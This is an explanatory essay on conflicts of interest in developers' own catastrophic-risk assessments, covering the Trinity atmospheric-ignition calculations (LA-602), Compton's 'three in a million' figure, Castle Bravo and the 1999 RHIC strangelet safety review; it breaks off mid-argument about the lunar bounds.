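# Conflicts of interest when developers assess the catastrophic risk of their own technology

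## Why it matters who writes a risk assessment

A risk assessment sets out how an activity could cause harm, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. When the harm could be catastrophic, the developer, meaning the laboratory, agency or company that builds or runs the technology, often writes the assessment. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. NASA assessed the danger from its own plutonium-powered spacecraft, and the companies that build the most capable AI models now assess the dangers of those models. These developers knew their technology better than most outsiders could, but they also had reasons to want to go ahead.

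In *The Black Hole Case*, the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2009) compared this arrangement to a pharmaceutical firm bringing a drug to market on the word of five of its own employees, who relied on research by one employee and by a scientist who had already arranged a visiting post at the firm. That would cause an enormous scandal. Yet CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, had openly used much the same process to rule out the danger that its Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that would consume the Earth.

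Johnson thought the collider was unlikely to destroy the Earth, and wrote that his research had made him more curious to see its results. But he objected to who had judged the risk. Whether an assessment is right is a separate question from whether the people who wrote it were in a position to be trusted, and evidence on one can leave the other open.

### What a conflict of interest is

An assessor has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose depending on the answer, whether or not this changes the answer they give. The code for United States federal judges, which Johnson (2016) cites as a comparison in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, works the same way. A judge must step aside from a case if he has a financial interest in it, or any other interest that the outcome could substantially affect. A judge who owns shares in the defendant company must step aside even if he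 is scrupulous and might well have reached the correct verdict.

A conflict of interest can distort even an honest person's assessment, because people can bend a result towards the one they expect without knowing it. Physicists once did this in the search for free quarks, particles that should carry a fraction of the usual unit of electric charge. Their calculations agreed very well with the fractions that theory predicted. When physicists reworked the calculations blind, adding a random offset to the data and removing it only at the end, the agreement disappeared.

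A conflict of interest does not make an assessment wrong. People with a great deal at stake are often right, and disinterested people also miscalculate. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent attacked the way physicists had reassured the public about colliders, but he accepted that the risk he was writing about is exactly zero if current theory is correct.

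An independent review is an assessment by people who have no stake in the project and whom the developer does not choose, pay or edit. A self-assessment is one that the developer writes, or that people with a stake write after the developer chooses them. Johnson observed that in a small field, having no formal post at the laboratory is not enough to make someone independent, because nearly everyone knows everyone else.

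One objection is that assessing a risk is ordinary research, in which the method of applying data and logic protects the result regardless of who uses it. On this view, which Johnson calls science-centred, the comparison with judges looks misplaced. In a later essay, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson answers that the protection depends on how simple the argument is. No amount of bias will persuade a physicist that two and two make five, but in a long chain of reasoning the author must repeatedly choose assumptions or data, and the author's preferences can influence each choice.

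### Money, career, loyalty and belief

The law recognises a financial stake more readily than any other. In a public laboratory, that stake is usually the billions already spent on a machine rather than personal profit. Sometimes the institution itself depends on the project. CERN had committed most of its resources to the Large Hadron Collider, and Johnson judged that without it CERN would have shrunk to nearly nothing.

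Career pressure affects individuals, including those the laboratory does not employ. Johnson considered the possible outcomes for a particle physicist with private doubts. If she speaks up and nothing happens, her colleagues laugh at her. If she speaks up and the disaster comes, she is vindicated only briefly. If her warning stops the machine, the field blames her for wrecking its best opportunity in a generation, and she can never show that she was right, because nobody runs the experiment. She does well only if she supports the machine and it turns out to be harmless. This reasoning is plausible, but Johnson names no one who followed it. There is firmer testimony from spaceflight. Johnson quotes the shuttle astronaut Mike Mullane, who recalled that he and his colleagues were "terrified of saying anything that might jeopardize our place in line", although their own lives were at risk.

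Loyalty to a field or a laboratory is harder to document. Samuel Goudsmit, who chaired the physics department at Brookhaven National Laboratory, wrote in 1957 that the new work on large accelerators required "personality traits which enhance loyalty". He wanted to bar anyone who might damage the cooperative spirit from using the accelerator, however good a physicist they were. Johnson concludes that a physicist who took a catastrophe scenario at all seriously could have expected to suffer for it. He may be right, but the passage he quotes is about teamwork and does not mention safety.

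Belief in a project can also bias the people who assess its risks. In 1942 Arthur Compton approved building the first nuclear reactor under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field, aware that a runaway reaction in the middle of the city would be a disaster. He did not tell the university's president. Compton later explained that the president, given his duty to the university, could only have said no, and added, "And this answer would have been wrong." Compton was certain the work should continue, so he took the decision away from the person most likely to refuse. Disclosure rules can reveal an assessor's shares and salary, but they do little to counter this kind of conviction.

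### Why catastrophe makes the conflict sharper

Experience tends to correct overly optimistic assessments of ordinary hazards. A drug company, for example, gives a new drug to a limited number of patients first, and statisticians count what happens to them. Most industries have learned to be safe through trial and error, but that requires survivors and a second attempt, and nobody can try out a planet-threatening experiment on a limited number of people.

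Liability is the other usual correction. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the English case behind the modern rule of strict liability, the court held that a landowner who accumulates something dangerous on his land does so "at his peril" and must pay for the damage if it escapes. Johnson points out that a catastrophic and irreversible risk is at everyone's peril. No payment could compensate for the deaths of millions of people, and in the worst cases no court would be left to order one. The prospect of paying therefore does almost nothing to make the developer more careful.

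The benefits and risks also fall on different people, a situation economists call moral hazard. The project gets the discoveries, budgets and promotions, while everyone alive shares the danger. Charles Perrow, a sociologist of industrial accidents whom Johnson draws on, pointed out that catastrophes are rare, so any one set of managers is unlikely to face one, and that many dangers lie dormant until the people who approved them have moved to other jobs. Managers who take the risk may therefore be judging their own interests correctly.

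The natural remedy is to have someone else assess the risk, but experts independent of the developers can be hard to find for catastrophic technologies. By CERN's count, half the world's particle physicists go there for their research. Johnson writes that the other half are an extended network of friends and acquaintances. He relies on the anthropologist Sharon Traweek, who studied particle physicists as a community and found that those who did not know each other well wanted to know each other better. A panel drawn entirely from outside the field would avoid the conflict of interest but might not be able to follow the argument.

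### Four points at which an interest can enter

Even if the assessor falsifies nothing, a conflict of interest can affect which scenarios a risk assessment examines, which assumptions it uses, where it places the burden of proof and how much risk it treats as acceptable.

Whoever writes a risk assessment decides which accidents deserve attention. Cassini, a probe NASA launched to Saturn in 1997, carried 72 pounds of plutonium. Before the launch, NASA put the chance that it would burn up in the atmosphere during a later swing past the Earth at less than one in a million. The agency considered accidents such as a micrometeoroid hitting a propellant tank, but in effect excluded software error by giving it a probability of 3 in a trillion. Cassini passed safely in August 1999. Weeks later, as Johnson recounts, NASA lost another probe, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of its software used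 English units instead of metric ones. One failure on a different mission doesn't establish the right figure for Cassini, but it is hard to reconcile with 3 in a trillion.

Assumptions matter just as much, since every model leaves something out. In 1954 the physicists at Los Alamos predicted a yield of five megatons for Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test. Their model ignored how lithium-7, the more common of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, would react when neutrons struck it. The actual yield was 15 megatons. The explosion trapped scientists in their bunkers, and its fallout killed a crewman on a Japanese fishing boat outside the closed area. Johnson treats this as an honest error. But if one reasonable-looking omission can make an estimate wrong by a factor of three, an assessor who wants a particular answer has many ways to reach it.

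The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled that he and Enrico Fermi both wanted to be conservative about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking every precaution. A developer who is eager to proceed will find Fermi's approach more convenient, because it leaves critics to prove the danger.

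Finally, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The acceptable-risk threshold, the level of risk above which an activity should not proceed, is a value judgement. Even an assessor who got the probability exactly right could not show scientifically that it was small enough. Kent complained that this decision was left, case by case, to the personal standards of whichever scientists the people in charge of an experiment chose to consult. Those standards may match neither the public's nor those of professional risk analysts. Johnson notes that, by contrast, American regulators dealing with other people's activities frequently treat a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person as grounds for action.

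### Estimates, bounds and expected deaths

Disputes about thresholds depend on what a risk figure means. A risk estimate is a figure for how probable a catastrophe is, while a risk bound is a figure that the assessor argues the probability does not exceed. The true probability may be far below the bound, or zero. Assessors usually derive a bound by arguing that if the danger were greater than a certain level, we should expect to have seen its effects by now, and we have not.

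Expected fatalities are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Take a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people:

1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1 expected fatality

If an event is estimated to have a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, the expected toll is one death. This is an average over many such events, since in any single case either a million people die or nobody does. If one in a million is only an upper bound on the probability, the expected toll is at most one and could be zero. With six billion people at risk, roughly the world's population when Kent was writing, a one-in-a-million probability gives 6,000 expected deaths.

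Members of the public who hear "no more than one in a billion" may easily mistake this upper bound for an estimate, which, as Johnson remarks, gives developers a reason to publish no number at all. The opposite mistake is to treat a bound that looks small as proof of safety. Kent suggests asking whether you would go ahead if you knew the true probability equalled the bound. If you would not, the bound is not enough to reassure you by itself, though it may still help alongside other arguments.

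### "They would die too"

Defenders of colliders answer most of these concerns by arguing that physicists value their own lives and love their children, so they would not support an experiment that would destroy the Earth. This makes it very hard to believe that the assessors privately expect a disaster, and Johnson agrees that they do not. But the disputed risks are about one in 100,000 or one in a million, and the relevant question at that level is whether particle physicists would tolerate a higher small risk than the rest of humanity would. Johnson answers, "Of course they might."

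If an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of ending the world, a physicist on the project and a farmer on another continent are equally likely to die from it. If it doesn't end the world, the physicist gets the experiment of a lifetime, while the farmer gains little or nothing. The physicist would therefore probably accept a higher risk than the farmer.

Johnson also believed that a published figure showed how much risk physicists considered acceptable. In 1999 the reviewers of a collider at Brookhaven wrote that one result left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent translated that result into an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth. (Johnson first gave the figure as one in 5,000, repeating an error in Kent's paper that Kent later corrected.) This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the figure was only an upper bound, the reviewers had separate theoretical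 arguments that they considered decisive, and they withdrew the word "comfortable" after Kent objected. Kent suspected that they had been confused when they wrote it.

Better evidence comes from people who risked their own lives. At the first atomic bomb test, the chemist George Kistiakowsky stood on a mound five miles from the tower instead of in the dugout because he had decided that the bomb would yield about one kiloton, but it yielded 18.6. Mullane's case is more relevant because he also put other people at risk. On his second shuttle flight, he stayed on the upper deck during re-entry to watch the glowing gas stream past the windows. His seat was below, next to the escape hatch, which he was supposed to open for the crew in an emergency. The whole crew shared the danger, but he got most of the benefit, which was the view. In his memoir, he doubts that the escape system would have worked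 anyway, an assessment that Johnson describes as perhaps self-serving.

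## The first atomic bomb test and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

As far as Kent could tell, the first man-made global catastrophe that scientists seriously investigated was the ignition of the atmosphere. During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, worried that the heat of the explosion might start nuclear reactions that would spread until the whole atmosphere had burned. The same physicists did the calculations and judged the test safe. They were right, but no one independent reviewed their work, and hardly anyone outside the project knew of the concern.

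### Who asked and who calculated

The question of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere came up at Berkeley in July 1942, when Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, met a handful of theorists to discuss how a bomb might work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), a history of early fusion research, lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present. Teller was already considering a larger weapon. Enrico Fermi had suggested to him in 1941 that an atomic explosion could ignite deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, and Teller now wondered whether such an explosion could also ignite the nitrogen in the air.

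Bethe told the rest of the story in a 1991 interview, which appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015). Oppenheimer "got quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday at a lake in Michigan. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he came back. Philip Ball's *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (Nautilus, 2023) dates the trip to July 1943, but Bethe's date of 1942 fits the Berkeley meeting better.

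At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski for a fuller treatment. The usually cited report, LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the first bomb test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945. The decision to go ahead must therefore have been based on earlier work, and less of that survives. There are references to an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller. The laboratory's official history, distributed in 1961 as Hawkins, Truslow and Smith's *Manhattan District History*, places "the most careful attention" to the question in the early period of the project. But David Hawkins wrote that part in 1946 and 1947, so he may have taken his figures from LA-602.

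Bethe said the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test. Teller was less definite. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere, but added that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, and making the earlier test look riskier helped make the next weapon look safe. But it would still be odd for him to volunteer this if the pre-test calculation had left no doubt.

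The mathematician Richard Hamming, who was also at Los Alamos, recalled that shortly before the test a man asked him to check some arithmetic, which turned out to concern the chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming told him that the arithmetic seemed correct but that he couldn't vouch for the formulas describing how oxygen and nitrogen would react, since nobody could have done experiments at the necessary energies. The man replied that he had wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics. When Hamming told a friend how much this troubled him, the friend said, "Never mind, Hamming, no one will ever blame you."

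The people in this account had different temperaments and disagreed freely, and Bethe readily told Teller he was wrong. That was a safeguard against mistakes, but it wasn't independent review, because they all worked for the project.

### Why the air does not burn

Atomic nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged. If they collide fast enough, they can overcome the repulsion and fuse or rearrange, which may release energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered reactions between two nitrogen nuclei the most dangerous of those possible in air.

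For a fire to spread through the air, each newly heated region must gain more energy from nuclear reactions than it loses. The gain depends on how often nuclei react and how much energy each reaction releases. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". In their most pessimistic case, any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react. They also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electron volts, the figure for an especially energetic one.

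The loss comes mainly from electrons. Fast nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and an electron gives off radiation when it swerves past a nucleus. Because air is transparent to this radiation, the energy escapes from the hot region instead of heating the gas. The ratio of the two quantities is the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy produced

If the factor is above one, the reaction dies out. Hawkins and colleagues put it at 60 at a temperature of three million electron volts, or about 35 billion degrees. That was a hundred times the temperature they expected at the start of a deuterium explosion, and the gap was even wider for an ordinary atomic bomb.

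The safety factor shrank as the assumed temperature rose, falling to roughly two near ten million electron volts, which LA-602 describes as a "disquieting" feature. Two further arguments offset this. First, to keep a reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature, which would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Second, in a fireball that large, the escaping light would collide with hot electrons and carry off still more of their energy, a process called Compton scattering. LA-602 also considers hydrogen nuclei in steam thrown up from the oceans and finds that they added little to the danger.

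A safety factor depends on the accuracy of the nuclear data behind it. Sam Cohen, another Los Alamos physicist, remembered a talk at which someone asked Teller whether his proposed hydrogen bomb would burn up the atmosphere. Teller replied that the safety margin was about a factor of ten. Asked how accurate his data were, he grinned and said they might be off by a factor of ten. Cohen adds that later measurements and calculations showed the margin to be far wider.

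LA-602 is less confident on its last page than at its start. It concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis. It also mentions a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some less simple way than the calculation allowed for. It warns that even if a reaction stopped within a few hundred metres, the shock and radioactive contamination "might become catastrophic on a world-wide scale".

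The best-known later study dates from 1979, after hundreds of nuclear tests. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood found that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear explosion under any circumstances. Igniting the oceans would require twenty times their actual deuterium content and a bomb of 20 million megatons. This settles the physics about as well as anything could, but even this confirmation came from a developer. Weaver and Wood worked at Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, and Wood was a protégé of Teller's.

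### Compton's "three in a million"

The public heard little about this until 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In her account, Compton had decided to stop the bomb if the calculations showed more than a three-in-a-million chance that it would destroy the world. The calculated figure was slightly lower, so the project went ahead.

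Kent looked in LA-602 for the origin of this number and found neither a risk estimate nor any result that could be used to derive one. A safety factor of 60 is a ratio of energies and does not translate simply into a probability. In April 2000 he asked Bethe about the number. Bethe answered through the physicist Kurt Gottfried that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe thought it made no sense to assign any probability, because a bomb could not produce the conditions needed for ignition.

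This wasn't Bethe's only explanation. In the 1970s he had blamed Buck, who in his view had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 1991 he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations, so the fear was still "spooking in his mind" when he gave the interview. Ball, in Nautilus, doubts how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent points out, however, that Compton apparently never corrected Buck, though she had described him as gambling with the future of humanity. There is also some confusion about the number, which Horgan gives as one in three million rather than three in a million, a ninefold difference.

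Hamming's story complicates Bethe's view a little, because Hamming remembered the man describing the calculation as a probability. Hamming wrote this long afterwards and may have used the word loosely. Compton probably did say something like this to Buck, but it is unlikely to have come from a calculation.

As a risk estimate, then, the figure is worthless. It is more useful as evidence of what Compton considered acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a true probability of three in a million would have meant:

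3/1,000,000 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900 expected fatalities

Many people might have accepted that risk in wartime to prevent a German victory. But Compton also told Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Taken literally, that rules out any risk. Germany had also surrendered by the time of the test, so the race that had justified the risk was over.

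If Buck's account is correct, one project leader privately decided how much risk was acceptable for everyone alive. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear-war planner who later wrote about the episode, found no evidence that the scientists had raised the question with civilian authorities. But Hitler did hear about a similar danger. According to Nautilus, his armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction was certain to stop, and got no clear answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star, but this was not why the German project stalled.

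If Buck's account is wrong, there may have been no threshold, in which case the test went ahead because Bethe and his colleagues were sure the danger was zero. Bethe told Horgan that as he watched the explosion he was worried only that a component he had helped design might fail. James Conant, one of the programme's senior administrators, was less sure. The flash lasted so much longer than he had expected that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire. He had heard people joking about that possibility a few minutes earlier.

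### Was the secret report more honest?

The government kept LA-602 secret until 1973. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that this secrecy made it more honest than the 1999 safety review of the collider at Brookhaven, which the laboratory published to calm public fears. In his view, LA-602 was written for colleagues out of curiosity about the answer, so it could admit uncertainty, while the Brookhaven reviewers already knew what they were supposed to find. He wrote that modern scientists who concede even a slight danger put the funding of their whole field at risk, so a serious assessment is possible only if the project is classified and the public has to wait fifty years to read it.

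Yudkowsky exaggerates a real difference in tone. He quoted LA-602 as leaving a "distinct possibility" of some other mode of burning, but the report's wording is "distant probability", a much weaker concession. He also wrote that the report does not begin by asserting any conclusions, but it opens with an abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, whose conclusion is that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started".

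Other secret documents from the same years are much less cautious. Teller dismissed the danger from the hydrogen bomb in one sentence of a letter to Fermi. Hawkins wrote in the official history, also secret at the time, that "science and common sense" assured the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere. If secrecy produced candour, these documents should be candid too. A simpler explanation for the caveats in LA-602 is that it was a technical paper, and technical papers often end with a call for more research.

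LA-602 may have been meant to reassure a worried outsider, though nothing proves it. In March 1946 the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman, who was not a nuclear physicist, wrote to Bethe about plans to explode an atomic bomb under water. He feared that it might ignite the sea, and wrote that to an outsider the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He worried mainly that the public would turn against science if it later learned how flimsy the case for safety had been. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, and LA-602 followed five months later.

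One of Yudkowsky's readers raised another objection, suggesting that the bomb physicists were free to mention a remaining risk because the military would fund them anyway, while collider physicists had no such guarantee. On this view, the difference was secure funding, which a public project could also have. The timing of LA-602 also suggests that the bomb physicists had little to lose by mentioning a risk. Atomic bombs had already gone off five times by the date on the report, so a caveat could no longer stop the first test. It could in principle have delayed the hydrogen bomb, but that was still years away.

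Another reader observed that society can't act on a secret assessment, because nobody outside learns the result. A committee would have to decide in private, which is close to what happened with Compton. The same reader thought that partisans would be biased even when writing only for each other, and that the world had been lucky that the people who wrote LA-602 were not committed to the tests. That is too generous to Teller, who co-wrote it and had been pursuing a hydrogen bomb since 1941. Others compared the arrangement to a car mechanic who both diagnoses the fault and charges for the repair, a conflict of interest that hiding the diagnosis from the customer would not fix.

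Yudkowsky later narrowed his claim, saying only that a classified analysis is better than none, other things being equal, which is probably right. Secrecy removes the pressure to reassure the public, but the assessors' careers and convictions can still bias them, and it excludes outsiders who might have caught a mistake.

### Castle Bravo: bias or error?

Eight years after LA-602, the same laboratory got a nuclear calculation badly wrong. Castle Bravo, the 1954 hydrogen bomb test, yielded three times the predicted five megatons because the designers had assumed lithium-7 was nearly inert and left out its reactions. Neutrons from the explosion broke the lithium-7 apart, producing tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily and so added to the blast.

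The evidence fits an honest error much better than a deliberate understatement. Weapon designers generally wanted large yields, and they had put their own colleagues in bunkers within reach of the explosion, which anyone who suspected 15 megatons would be unlikely to do. But a lower predicted yield also meant a smaller danger zone to clear and fewer awkward questions about fallout, so an interest in going ahead could have encouraged the mistake. The evidence doesn't rule out that people looked less hard for a missing reaction because the existing answer suited them. Detecting this effect would require comparing predictions with results over many tests to see whether the errors fell mostly on the convenient side.

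The physicists also used different methods for the two calculations. They assumed the worst about the atmosphere wherever they lacked a measurement, but for Bravo they used their best guess, with a range of about four to eight megatons, and based the danger zone on it. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that an ordinary engineering safety factor of three would have covered the actual yield. If the designers had followed LA-602's policy of assuming the worst about every unmeasured reaction, they would probably have accounted for the lithium-7.

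An oversight like the one at Bravo would have mattered less in LA-602, which already assumed that every pair of nitrogen nuclei that touched would react. But pessimistic inputs protect only against errors in the inputs, not against argument error, the chance that the reasoning itself is mistaken. The "less simple" mode of burning that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could not rule out was a possibility of that kind.

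## The 1999 safety review of the Brookhaven collider

In 1999 physicists at Brookhaven, a US government laboratory on Long Island, had to answer a fear much like the one at Los Alamos, this time in public. They were about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a ring in which two beams of gold nuclei travel in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light and collide. They hoped to melt the nuclei into a quark-gluon plasma, a hot mix of the particles that make up protons and neutrons. According to the laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999), close to 1,000 scientists from 90 institutions would work on the experiments.

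The alarm started on the letters page of *Scientific American*, which ran an article about RHIC in March 1999 and received many worried letters. In July it printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who asked whether the collider could make a tiny black hole that would devour the planet. Frank Wilczek, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, wrote the reply. He dismissed black holes but raised another possibility, the strangelet, and compared it to ice-nine, a fictional substance that freezes any ocean it touches. Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", as Johnson notes, but within weeks the *Sunday Times* published an article headlined "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

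### Who wrote the review

Before the end of July, Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to compile the arguments about the safety of each scenario in one report, a narrower task than deciding whether the collider should run. The four were Wilczek, Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. Marburger had already given his own answer when he announced the review, saying that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at such energies for billions of years without harm.

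The four committee members finished their report on 28 September. Brookhaven celebrated the collider's commissioning on 4 October and announced two days later that the report was on its website. Jaffe, who chaired the committee, said there were no credible mechanisms for a catastrophe and no reason to delay.

The review was a self-assessment, because the developer chose the authors and they had a stake in the project, but it is easy to overstate how direct that stake was. Johnson, citing the federal judge Richard Posner, who wrote a book on catastrophic risks, says that three of the four were experimenters at the collider. That can't be right, because two of the four, Jaffe and Wilczek, are theorists. Busza did lead the team behind one of RHIC's detectors, and Sandweiss was an experimenter who had searched for strangelets at an older Brookhaven accelerator.

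The theorists had weaker ties to the project. All four authors held research grants from the Department of Energy, which owned the laboratory and paid for the collider. Jaffe had also co-written one of the basic papers on strange matter in 1984. Few people were better qualified to judge the danger, and most of those who were would also have depended on the department for funding.

### How a strangelet could destroy the Earth

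Protons and neutrons are made of two light kinds of quark, called up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays into the lighter ones. But two quarks of the same kind cannot occupy the same state, so squeezing many together forces some into high-energy states. Turning some of those into strange quarks can lower the total energy. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that matter with many strange quarks might be more stable than ordinary nuclei, even without external pressure. A strangelet is a hypothetical small lump of this strange matter. Ordinary nuclei would not turn into strangelets by themselves, because many of their quarks would have to change at once.

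Kent breaks the disaster into five steps, all of which must be possible:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Some strangelets are stable with a negative electric charge.
3. Collisions at RHIC can make a negative strangelet that lasts long enough to do harm.
4. The strangelet survives the further collisions that slow it down in the surrounding matter.
5. It absorbs nuclei and grows in a runaway reaction that eventually consumes the Earth.

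A strangelet's charge matters because nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel them, gather a cloud of electrons and sit harmlessly in the material like an odd kind of atom. A negative strangelet would attract a nearby nucleus and absorb it. It would briefly become positive, then absorb electrons until it was negative again and could attract the next nucleus. Jaffe, Busza and the two other reviewers wrote in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that they knew of "no barrier to the rapid growth" of such an object. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), three physicists at CERN, estimated in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that it would end as a ball about 100 metres in radius with roughly the mass of the Earth. If the process ran away, the planet would explode like a small supernova.

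The reviewers also considered black holes and a third scenario, in which a collision tips empty space into a more stable state and the change spreads through the universe at the speed of light. Here they had a very strong bound. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated in 1983 that about 10^47 comparable cosmic-ray collisions had already taken place in the region of space and time that could have affected us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11 in ten years, so the probability of a disaster was at most:

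2 × 10^11 ÷ 10^47 = 2 × 10^-36

For strangelets the evidence from nature was much weaker, and the reviewers gave this scenario most of their attention.

### The argument from theory

Jaffe and colleagues thought the first three steps unlikely, and the third the least likely. In their models, which they admitted were rough, strange matter held together only if they assumed unusual values for the forces between quarks. They called its stability "unlikely, but not impossible". Small lumps would be less stable than large ones, because the surface adds energy and a small lump has more surface for its size.

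It was even more doubtful that a strangelet would have a negative charge. Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks have no net charge, but strange quarks are heavier, so a strangelet should contain slightly fewer of them and have a positive charge. The reviewers could get a negative charge by assuming much stronger forces between the quarks, but that assumption also tended to make the strange matter fall apart.

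Even if negative strangelets could exist, RHIC would be unlikely to produce them. A strangelet is a cold, dense object, and a collision between gold nuclei is at least ten times too hot for one to condense. Data from Brookhaven's older accelerator, the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), showed that clumps become about fifty times rarer with each extra proton or neutron. The reviewers assumed that each strange quark would make a clump another five times rarer. At those rates, a strangelet with the mass of 20 protons and 16 strange quarks would appear about once in 10^43 collisions. That strangelet would be positively charged and therefore harmless. A negative one of the same size would need about six more strange quarks, so it would be even rarer.

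Experiments at the AGS and at CERN had looked for strangelets and found none. The AGS search only limited production to less than about one strangelet per billion collisions, and at that rate RHIC could still have made 200 in ten years. The result is more reassuring if strangelets become rarer as the collision energy rises, as nearly all the models predicted. The one exception was strangeness distillation, in which the plasma cools by shedding particles from its surface and leaves strange quarks behind. The reviewers argued that collisions at CERN did not appear to cool this way.

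The reviewers concluded that several independent arguments would all have to be wrong for RHIC to be dangerous. This is a strong case, though the arguments may be less independent than they look, since most of them rely on approximations to the same theory of the forces between quarks. Accepted theory can also change. Johnson points out that Wilczek, in his letter, had ruled out black holes on assumptions that later advances in string theory undermined. This did not make black holes at RHIC likely, but it is an example of argument error in the exchange that started the controversy.

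### The argument from the Moon

The reviewers therefore looked for places where similar collisions had already happened naturally. Some cosmic rays are heavy nuclei, and they can strike the iron in the Moon's soil because the Moon has no atmosphere to stop them. The reviewers estimated that iron nuclei with at least the energy of the AGS beams have struck iron on the Moon about 10^28 times in five billion years. If even one of those collisions had made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest there, the Moon would now be strange matter.

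Cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon differ from those at RHIC, however. At RHIC, two nuclei of equal speed meet head-on, so anything they create can be almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, the debris keeps moving, and a fast strangelet would probably break up against other nuclei before it stopped. The reviewers allowed for this by assuming that only one in ten million strangelets created on the Moon survived.

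They then assumed that RHIC would make exactly one dangerous strangelet in ten years, and calculated how many the same rate per collision would have left on the Moon. One divided by that number is the upper bound on RHIC's risk, because if the risk were any higher, the Moon should have received more than one strangelet on average. The result depends heavily on which lunar collisions count as equivalent to those at RHIC.

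| Lunar collisions treated as equivalent | Strangelets surviving on the Moon if RHIC made one | Original bound for ten years | Revised bound for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 5 billion | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, AGS energy | 50,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in 1 million |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 0.1 | none | none |

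The original report gave only the numbers of strangelets, and Kent turned them into bounds. The revised bounds are ten times tighter because the reviewers included the chance that a strangelet made at RHIC would also break up before stopping. They had left this out at first to be cautious.

Gold striking iron at RHIC's energy is the closest match to the real experiment, but it gives no bound because such cosmic rays are too rare. Jaffe and colleagues relied most on iron striking iron at a lower energy, reasoning that strangelets should be easier to make at low energies and that iron is heavy enough to stand in for gold. These reasons are sensible, but they come from theory, so the evidence from the Moon was not an independent check on that theory.

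In public, people often made the argument without these qualifications. The Harvard Crimson's *Safe at Any Speed* quotes the physicist Gerald Gabrielse, who argued that cosmic rays had bombarded the Moon for ages without harming it. Posner had already answered this in his book by pointing out that hitting a fixed target is different from colliding head-on.

### "A comfortable margin of error"

The reviewers' remark about "a comfortable margin of error" referred to the bounds they got by using RHIC's energy instead of the lower one, or gold instead of iron. Kent replied that "no sane person" would try to reassure the public with a bound as weak as one in 10,000.

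His objection rests on simple arithmetic. If RHIC was certain to make one strangelet, the Moon would have received 10,000 on the assumptions behind that bound. Suppose instead that RHIC's true risk is one in 10,000. The average number on the Moon is then:

1/10,000 × 10,000 = 1

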